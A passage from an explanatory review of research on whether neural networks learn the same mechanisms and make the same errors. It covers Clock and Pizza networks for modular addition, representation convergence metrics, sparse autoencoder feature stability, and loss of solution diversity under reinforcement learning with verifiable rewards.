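| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.9 |

Each circle's signal nearly vanishes at one of these differences, but the other two still contribute. If the circles count equally, the sum never falls below about 0.9. The circles work like an ensemble inside one network, since each is weak on different inputs. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, and the full network answered all of them correctly. The full network also had three fainter circles at double the main frequencies, where numbers opposite each other on a main circle land on the same point because doubling half a turn gives a full turn. Removing these fainter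 circles lowered accuracy only to 99.7%.

An ordinary test would not distinguish this network from a Clock network, since both answer every question correctly when intact. But when the researchers isolated single circles, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference but varied with the sum of a and b. Zhong and colleagues had not expected this variation and attribute it to an imperfect final step. Damage or noise would therefore probably affect different questions first in the two networks.

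Two Pizza networks can also have different weak spots if their frequencies differ, and the random seed influences those frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual neurons during training. Each neuron's starting weights are a random mixture of all frequencies, but one frequency grows faster than the rest and comes to dominate. This is usually a frequency that starts out strong and is already well aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

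With enough neurons, a network learns every frequency. He and colleagues prove that, for an idealised network of this kind, opposite pairs are no longer a special problem. The correct answer gets a high score, and the only other peaks, half as high, are at 2a and 2b. With a modulus of 23, for example, 3 + 9 produces a main peak at 12 and smaller ones at 6 and 18. A new seed would therefore not change the weak spots of such a network, because they no longer depend on which frequencies it learned.

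### What moved networks from one method to the other

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetry, measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In the Pizza method, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are the same. In the Clock method, the response to a change in a depends on b, and vice versa. Gradient symmetry was 99% for a typical Pizza network and 33% for a typical Clock network.

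Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference between a and b, divided by the spread of those scores among all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mainly on the difference, as the Pizza formula predicts. The same two networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85.

The researchers then varied the strength of attention from 0, where every input has the same fixed weight and the network adds the embeddings, to 1, which is normal attention. Networks mostly learned the Pizza method when attention was weak and the Clock method when it was strong, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock method. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width improves the ordinary layers more than it improves attention. They report that starting weights can also affect which method a network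 learns. With a very wide network and normal attention, they obtained a Pizza network after several tries.

Networks often ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel, one on each circle. Some may have used the Clock method on one circle and the Pizza method on another. Zhong and colleagues infer this from networks with intermediate measurements, but they give no count of such hybrids.

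The two methods also cover only a minority of the successful networks. Circular embeddings appeared in 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the study leaves their methods for later work.

### Whether the two methods are one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods follow one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives a way to find a number from its remainders. For example, a number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a number that leaves 10 when divided by 13 could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 (7 × 13) on both lists is 10. A prime modulus doesn't split up this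 way, but each neuron narrows down the answer by responding to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several circles together identify one number.

The scheme needs few circles. McCracken and colleagues prove a formula for the number of random frequencies required. Four are enough for a modulus of 59 to give the correct answer at least a 50% chance of leading every wrong answer by a tenth of the correct answer's score. A modulus ten times as large needs six. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and Pizza methods to two programs that implement the same search procedure but store their data differently. However, their formula adds up Clock scores and omits the factor that weakens the Pizza signal for opposite pairs, which is partly why the two methods look alike at this level of description.

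Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure Clock method "does not occur naturally in practice". They trained hundreds of networks and examined the values entering the first ordinary layer. These values mostly formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza method, rather than the circle they would form if attention had already added the angles. This was true even in networks with normal attention, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. On this account, attention multiplies only weakly, and later layers do most of the computation.

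This is good evidence against a clean division between the two methods, but it does not show that the networks are equivalent. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared networks with constant and normal attention using a statistical distance that is zero for identical groups. The distance was 0.02 to 0.03 for first-layer geometry, but 0.78 for gradient symmetry. The groups differed strongly in gradient symmetry on average, but they overlapped, so it cannot classify every network correctly.

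They also studied networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Their values form a torus, the surface of a ring, and the strength of the signal barely depends on the difference between a and b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as one family because a simple projection turns the torus into the disc. But this projection adds the two points together, which moves every opposite pair to the centre, so networks from the same family can have different weak spots.

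Whether two networks use the same algorithm thus depends on how finely one describes it.

| Level of description | Clock and Pizza networks | What it reveals about weak spots |
|---|---|---|
| The sum they compute | Same | Nothing |
| Narrowing down the answer with several circles | Same | More circles give a clearer answer |
| Multiplying coordinates or averaging points | Different | Whether opposite pairs weaken the signal |
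| The frequencies of the circles | Can differ even between two Pizza networks | Which pairs give the weakest signal |

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) goes into finer detail by investigating how the middle layer doubles the angle, a step that Zhong and colleagues had checked by trying every input. The two lower rows of the table are the useful ones for predicting failures.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, reach a similar view from theory. They find that definitions of "the same algorithm" fail unless one first chooses a level of description. They also propose a way to compare networks without working out their methods. It involves altering each network in ways that keep its method, then checking whether the network's internal activity is more like that of its own altered versions than that of the other network.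 They tried this on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sort the list and two count. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test can also measure degrees of similarity.

### From toy networks to language models

Experiments on modular addition show that networks with the same training data and perfect accuracy can use different methods and have different weaknesses. They cannot show how common this is in large models, which learn many tasks at once from text and whose methods nobody knows in advance. They also don't measure shared failures, because the networks compared made no errors.

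Some of the mechanism appears in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines circles with a straight line, and add them with the Clock method. But a model can also represent values in a circle without using clock arithmetic to add them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, but when asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary decimal numbers and then converts 14 to February.

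Different language models also appear to use different methods for the same task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports this for models of around a billion parameters from several families. Sun and Toneva applied their similarity test to OpenAI's GPT-2 models and the Pythia models, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Similarity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

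Such comparisons are harder to interpret than those between toy networks, because researchers cannot be sure they have found the whole method. They often look for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to perform the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, using tokens that ranged from common to rare. Connections found with common tokens also worked for rare ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The apparent differences came largely from the extraction procedure, which can choose among many sets of connections that work equally well.

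*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Several incompatible algorithms passed the usual tests for an explanation of how the network works, and some matched it in more than one place.

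## Whether large models form the same internal representations

Researchers rarely know a large model's full method, but they can record its representations and compare them with another model's. They run the same inputs through both models and save a layer's activity for each input as a vector (a list of numbers). They cannot compare the vectors number by number, because the seventh unit in one network need not correspond to the seventh unit in another. They therefore compare relations between inputs, such as whether each model gives similar vectors to a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog.

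*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and even types of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, pictures and captions are shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either would recover the same structure behind them. If this is right, models will become more alike as they improve, and they might also fail in more similar ways.

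### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another. The researchers then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the pictures.

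Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why models might converge on the same representations. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer suit many tasks than suit one. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this preference grows with network size.

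The second reason assumes a single best representation, which may not exist. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified network whose representations can converge perfectly, even though most of its equally good solutions have different representations. Convergence in such a network must therefore come from how training selects among these solutions.

Huh and colleagues also note that a caption leaves out much of what a picture shows, and that no picture fully conveys a sentence about freedom of speech, which could limit how far vision and language models converge. They add that specialised systems may not converge. The similarity between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

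### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

The 0.16 is a neighbour overlap, the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. An input's neighbours in a model are the inputs with the closest vectors. Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so the models shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average. This is far from complete agreement but well above the overlap expected by chance for unrelated representations, which is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or about 0.01 here.

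Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole tables of similarities. Suppose that two models represent each of six pictures by a single number:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with k = 1 the neighbour overlap is 1. For CKA, one first subtracts the mean, 4.5, from every number. The similarity of two pictures is the product of their centred numbers (for longer vectors, the sum of such products). Cat and pear have a similarity of −4.5 × 4.5 = −20.25 in model A and −0.5 × 4.5 = −2.25 in model B. If K and L are the two complete tables of similarities, then

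CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² ).

This is 1 for tables that are identical up to a scale factor, but here it is 0.26 because the models arrange the three groups differently.

CKA can also be high when two models give inputs different nearest neighbours. If one model places six inputs at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103 and another places them at 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101, every input's nearest neighbour changes, yet CKA is 0.999. The distance between the two groups of three is so large that the changes within each group barely affect CKA.

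### Calibration with shuffled data

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that raw similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations have nothing in common. Larger models use vectors with more dimensions, and CKA between unrelated representations increases with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. In the largest models tested, this ratio was eight. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

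Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they take a threshold, τ, that unrelated data exceed only about 5% of the time. For measures with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the observed score is below τ. A large model with a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 gets 0.17, while a small one with a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10 gets 0.33. The calibration reverses their order.

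Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between raw CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86, and calibration lowered it to 0.45. The trends in other measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs also disappeared after calibration. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

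Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower Aristotelian hypothesis, that capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is consistent with Huh and colleagues' main evidence, which was also neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues reject only the inference from shared neighbours to a shared model of reality.

### What exactly converges

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. It was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with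 model size.

Next they gave less weight to a shared link the more its length differed between the models. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at the mildest setting, 39% at a setting ten times as strict, and almost nothing at one a hundred times as strict. Average scores at these settings fell to about 85%, 37% and 6% of their original values, at nearly the same rate for neighbours and trees. This weighting was bound to lower scores, but the increase with model size also flattened, which suggests that models converge on which inputs belong together much more than on distances.

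In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) questioned both conclusions a month later. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that models shared. Most of the supposedly global agreement was therefore agreement about nearest neighbours. Nearly all pairs of models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this agreement did not clearly increase with model size.

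Shi and colleagues also found that the missing CKA trend can result from calibrating the best match over all layers. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for three LLaMA-1 models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for the Pythia models. When they compared fixed layers, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four model families. It is therefore still unclear whether representations converge globally. Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. For one family, rescaling the vectors without first clipping extreme values reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap.

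The number of inputs also affects the measured overlap. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link between language ability and neighbour overlap becomes much weaker when the test set grows from 1,024 pictures to a million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap on larger sets to a stricter test, because the ten nearest of a million pictures are much closer matches than the ten nearest of a thousand. They found that the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384, but the chance level fell faster, so the overlap rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance. The overlap between Pythia models that differed only in seed hardly changed with the size of the test set. New training runs of one model therefore seem to share fine distinctions that vision and language models do not.

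The latest results come from *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026), which compared 21 newer language models with a vision model. Neighbour overlap had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on a knowledge test when the captions came from Wikipedia, and 0.66 when they were careful human descriptions. Shortening the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Overlap also correlated with scores on science questions, but its correlation with scores on mathematical word problems was not significant.

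On the Wikipedia data, Herbst and colleagues also found that the overlap between a vision model and a language model peaked at 0.14, while two vision models reached 0.54 and two language models about 0.5. Even models that work with the same kind of input disagreed on about half of the ten nearest neighbours.

None of these scores identifies what the models have in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what representations would be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of the problem, using the example of a pattern of activity that occurs both for horses and for cows seen in the dark. The pattern might represent horses, with some mistakes, or anything that looks like a horse. Correlations between models cannot determine which interpretation is right, because two models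 may share a confusion.

### Features that depend on the tool

CKA and neighbour overlap compare whole vectors. To look for individual concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activity of a larger one. It approximates each vector h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + z₃e₃ + …

Each feature e is a fixed direction, and each z is how much of that feature is present. At any moment, z is zero for most features. Researchers label a feature by reading the text that activates it. One feature may respond to percent signs and another to adverbs such as "often". Some hoped that labeling features would produce a complete list of a model's concepts, which they could use to check its safety.

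Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. Only 42% of their features had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. The figure was 30% for larger autoencoders, with 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The language model was the same in each comparison, so these differences came from the autoencoders. Many features without a counterpart had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder misses concepts that another would find.

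Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction of GPT-2's activity. Removing them damaged it only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

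The unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same subspace, the set of all directions that a group of features can produce in combination. Each run may therefore have picked different directions to describe the same subspace. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 80 independent features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it accounts for all of those in GPT-2.

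Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 network with random weights found almost no stable features, meaning features that recur across seeds. Automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of the features they did find. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than a convincing label that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

To test for variety in the network, researchers can instead keep the autoencoder fixed and change the network. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an autoencoder on one 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied it to copies trained from other seeds. It did worse than a constant guess. After a single rotation of the second network's vectors, it worked almost as well as an autoencoder trained on that network. Most of the apparent difference between the networks was therefore a difference in coordinates. A rotation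 changes the numbers in each vector but preserves the distances and angles between vectors, so it leaves CKA and neighbour overlap unchanged.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this account. Features from the two networks already pointed in very similar directions before the rotation, which a random rotation should have made impossible. Paulo and Belrose warn that autoencoders can match just because they started from the same seed, which may have happened here. The models were also tiny, and McCann leaves testing large ones to others.

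### Similar representations and similar errors

Huh et al. and Herbst et al. related the similarity of models' representations to each model's test scores, which don't measure whether models fail on the same problems. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured both representations and errors. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 language models from eight families. Their main comparisons covered all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

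| Answers of the two models | CKA |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |

The representations were most alike on problems that both models got wrong, except in mathematics, where they were more alike on easy problems than on hard ones. Usama and Chang did not calibrate their CKA scores, which are sensitive to which problems are in a group. But neighbour overlap, which has a low chance level, was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), so the pattern is probably not just an artefact of CKA.

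These results do not show that similar representations cause shared errors. Similarity was also higher when only one model was right than when both were, and higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). The scores compare groups of problems, so they do not show whether the pairs of models with the most similar representations share the most errors.

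Part of the similarity does not come from learning. Networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, and higher neighbour overlap too. Usama and Chang attribute this to the shared architecture and conclude that training makes models less similar. Two random networks of similar design may well give similar vectors to texts that share many words. These results don't refute Huh and colleagues, who compared trained models of different ability, but they make a high raw similarity score weak evidence of a shared understanding.

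Usama and Chang claim, from a comparison of layers, that models form similar representations but reason differently. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict from the activity whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that models represent a problem in similar ways and then process it differently. However, the researchers compared only activity in later layers, not steps of reasoning. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another measurement, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

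In theory, two networks can also have different representations but make the same errors, or the reverse. Doubling an internal value in a network and halving the weights applied to it leaves every output the same but changes the distances between representations. Shi and colleagues found such differences in linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to reproduce their input. Without a penalty on large weights, no two runs agreed on distances to the required precision, however much data they had. With the penalty, runs agreed reliably when they had about 4,000 examples or more. The Clock and Pizza networks, too, gave the same answers with different internal activity. Conversely, two networks can have identical representations and make different errors because their final layers process them differently. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that similarity of representations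 and similarity of outputs can be completely dissociated.

Similar representations can still make shared failures more likely. If two vision models place an unusual photograph of a wolf among photographs of huskies, and both learned their final layers from similar labels, they will probably both call it a husky. Averaging the similarity of their representations over a thousand ordinary pictures reveals little about such cases. A direct test would check, across many pairs of equally accurate models, whether pairs with more similar representations also have higher error correlation or error agreement.

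Usama and Chang recommend choosing models for an ensemble by how differently they behave on problems of a given difficulty, rather than by how different their representations are. They did not build ensembles to test this, but the advice is consistent with how voting works, since the result depends only on the models' answers.

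## How many different solutions a trained language model gives

A single language model can serve as an ensemble. It picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Engineers often draw dozens of answers, then take a vote or run a program that picks out a correct one. This only helps if the answers vary, and the training that has made language models good at mathematics and programming tends to reduce that variety.

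### Sampling, temperature and pass@k

At each step, a language model computes a score z for every possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

probability of token s = exp(z_s / T) / Σ exp(z / T).

The sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always produces the most probable token. A higher temperature gives more varied answers but also more mistakes, because it makes unsuitable tokens more likely.

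Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and for a benchmark it is the average over all problems. A problem that the model solves only 5% of the time has a pass@64 of 96%. Repeated answers resemble Eckhardt and Lee's independently written programs: on any one problem they fail independently, but they all fail more often on the hard ones.

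Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, can rise while pass@64 falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If, after training, it always solves one problem and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 50% and its pass@64 drops to the same figure.

### Why equal rewards favour one answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model generates several answers to each problem, often 8 or 16. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The updated model generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

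Training favors the correct method a model already uses most, even though every correct answer earns the same reward. This happens because the model learns only from answers it has just generated. Suppose it uses method A in 30% of its answers and method B in 10%, both of them correct, and the other 60% are wrong. Of 16 answers, about five will use A and one or two will use B, so training reinforces A about three times as often. The next group then contains even more answers that use A.

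Building on earlier theoretical work, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, analyse a simplified model in which each method has a single score and a probability π. If P is the total probability of a correct answer, the average update raises a correct method's score in proportion to

π(1 − P).

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. After one update of that size, A rises from 30% to 38% of answers and B from 10% to 11%. Wrong answers have become less common, but A is now 3.4 times as common as B, up from 3 times. Once few wrong answers remain, A grows while B shrinks, and in the limit A has all the probability, even though any mixture of A and B would have earned the same reward.

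The calculation leaves out a good deal, including that methods in a real network share weights, so training on one may strengthen another. But it helps explain why lost methods rarely come back, since training cannot reward an answer that never appears. A method that the model uses 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 answers, and one that it uses 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance.

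### ModeBench

To measure this effect, d'Aliberti and colleagues published the benchmark ModeBench in October 2026. Each problem has several correct solutions. A program checks each answer and identifies its solution mode, so nobody has to judge whether two answers are really different. The benchmark has five kinds of task, each at five levels of difficulty.

| Task | What the model must produce | Answers with the same solution mode share | Average known modes, easiest level |
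|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points of a network, with linked points different | The colour of every point | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A calculation that reaches a target from given numbers | The calculation, apart from the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python | A function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | All four divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | A series of operations that solves an equation | All intermediate equations | 5 |
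| PantryPlan | Amounts of ingredients that meet dietary limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

In one Countdown problem, the goal is to make 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9. Both 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 ÷ 3 are correct, and they count as different modes.

The diversity score is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem have different modes. If q is the share of correct answers in each mode,

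diversity = 1 − Σ q².

A 90/10 split between two modes scores 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and an even split scores 0.5. The formula excludes wrong answers, so a model cannot raise its score just by being right more often. Dividing 1 by (1 − diversity) gives the effective number of modes, which is 1.2 for the 90/10 split and 2 for the even one.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on each kind of task using three versions of RLVR. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after training with one of the versions.

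Seven leading commercial and open-weight models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave highly concentrated answers, with averages of 1.17 to 1.47 effective modes. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 128 third-level graph-colouring problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were right, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. About 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were the same, compared with 19% if the model had chosen evenly among the known colourings.

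Asking many more times did not help much. With 512 answers per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.7 colourings at that level. On the Python problems, which had an average of about 355 known modes, it found 1.3. It did better on PantryPlan, where it found five to seven of about 16 known sets of ingredients.

These figures do not show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration in the commercial models, because outsiders cannot test the same models without it. The prompt also affects the number of modes. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed hints about the order of operations from some MathIR problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly one more mode per eight correct answers. With the model's explicit reasoning switched off, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased modes per eight answers from 0.67 to 1.15 but lowered accuracy from 62% to 56%. Raising Kimi K3's temperature from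 1 to 1.5 lowered its accuracy from 97% to 21%, mostly because its answers ran until they hit the length limit.

Mixing answers from two models can recover some variety because the models concentrate on different solutions. If one model always gives colouring A and another always gives colouring B, eight answers from either contain one colouring, while four from each contain two. Across all 21 pairs of the seven models, every mixture contained 0.12 to 0.27 more modes than the average of its two models alone. Only ten mixtures contained more modes than both of their models, presumably because a varied model loses some variety when a repetitive one supplies half the answers. The gain is in the number of different correct answers, which doesn't show whether the two models fail on the same problems.

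### Replay

As a remedy, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose storing one correct example of each solution mode the model finds for a training problem. The model still learns from fresh answers, but it also trains on the stored examples (called replay), with equal weight for each mode however often it comes up. In the simplified model, replay changes the score of a stored mode in proportion to 1/k − π, where k is the number of stored modes and π is the mode's current probability. Replay therefore raises the score most for modes that have almost disappeared.

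In one experiment with a model of half a billion parameters, replay raised both accuracy and diversity.

| Training | Pass@8 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR alone | 44% | 0.004 |
| With replay of one solution per problem | 71% | 0.218 |
| With replay of every solution found | 80% | 0.372 |

A single stored solution provided most of the gain in pass@8 and more than half of the gain in diversity, so equal weighting of modes explains only part of the improvement. The rest may come from simply having a training signal. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average, so they provide no signal for ordinary RLVR. On the Python problems, only 1.5% of ordinary updates contained any signal. Running ordinary training for 50% longer did not close the gap.

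d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the extra solutions were useful. They took four correct answers to a problem and then removed an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. After training with replay, the chance that at least one answer still worked was 20 percentage points higher for graph colouring and 10 for PantryPlan, but it hardly changed for MathIR. Replay also cannot preserve a solution that the model never finds, and most of these tests used small models and problems with short answers.

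### Solutions that a model no longer begins

A solution can disappear from a model's answers because the model no longer starts it or because the model can no longer finish it. In August 2026, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated these two possibilities using Countdown, where a program can list every solution. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. For each opening b,

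P(solve through b) = P(begin with b) × P(finish correctly after b).

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 test problems at several points.

| Point in training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 0.1% | 23% | 10% |
| Step 50 | 5% | 60% | 34% |
| Step 275 | 29% | 39% | 11% |

Training first widened the range of solutions, at least partly by teaching the model the required format, which it had followed in fewer than 3% of its answers before training. By step 275, the range had shrunk by two thirds. The share of solutions the model found also fell, from 56% to 29%, on the 58 problems it solved at both steps 50 and 275. Accuracy rose to 32% at step 150, then fell to 29% by step 275.

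The researchers then supplied the opening with a prompt such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, this raised the rate at which the model completed a solution with the chosen opening from 2% to 21%. The same help got the step-50 model to only 11%, so the model had become better at finishing solutions. For 28 openings that it had used at step 50 but never in 320 answers at step 275, the later model finished 53% of its attempts when given the opening, so it could still carry out these solutions but no longer began them on its own.

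This explanation does not cover every loss, because the model at step 275 failed all 2,048 attempts at each of 33 problems it had solved at step 50. For anyone who relies on sampling repeated answers, these are new failures that more samples are unlikely to fix.

Asking the model to use a different method barely increased the range of solutions. Blending some of its later layers with their weights from training step 50 worked better, raising the share of solutions found from 11% to 15% without reducing accuracy. In a separate comparison, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions had 33% accuracy and found 71% of the solutions, while a model trained with RLVR had 43% accuracy and found 27%. The fine-tuned model found more solutions when its training data contained more solutions per problem.

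RLVR also does not necessarily narrow the range of solutions much. Zhou and Li tested successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters, on six mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 45% after supervised fine-tuning to 61% after RLVR, while the variety of its first calculations fell only slightly.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue from the fall in pass@k at large k that RLVR does not extend what a model can solve. They argue that training makes good answers more frequent, but the base model could already produce them. Liu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *ProRL*, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries.

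*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides some support for Yue and colleagues. It examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RLVR, judged by its most probable answer, and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the model from before RLVR, it solved all 29. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. These were easy problems, however, and new abilities are more likely to show up on hard ones.

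Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls but dispute what it means. When a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p changes pass@k at a rate of

k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, that suggests p is about 1/8. Pass@256 is then already almost 100%, so more training on that problem can hardly improve it. That training can still concentrate the model's answers on the methods it already uses most, which may make other problems harder to solve. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Most updates in standard RLVR are overtraining because they use problems the model has already solved at least once.

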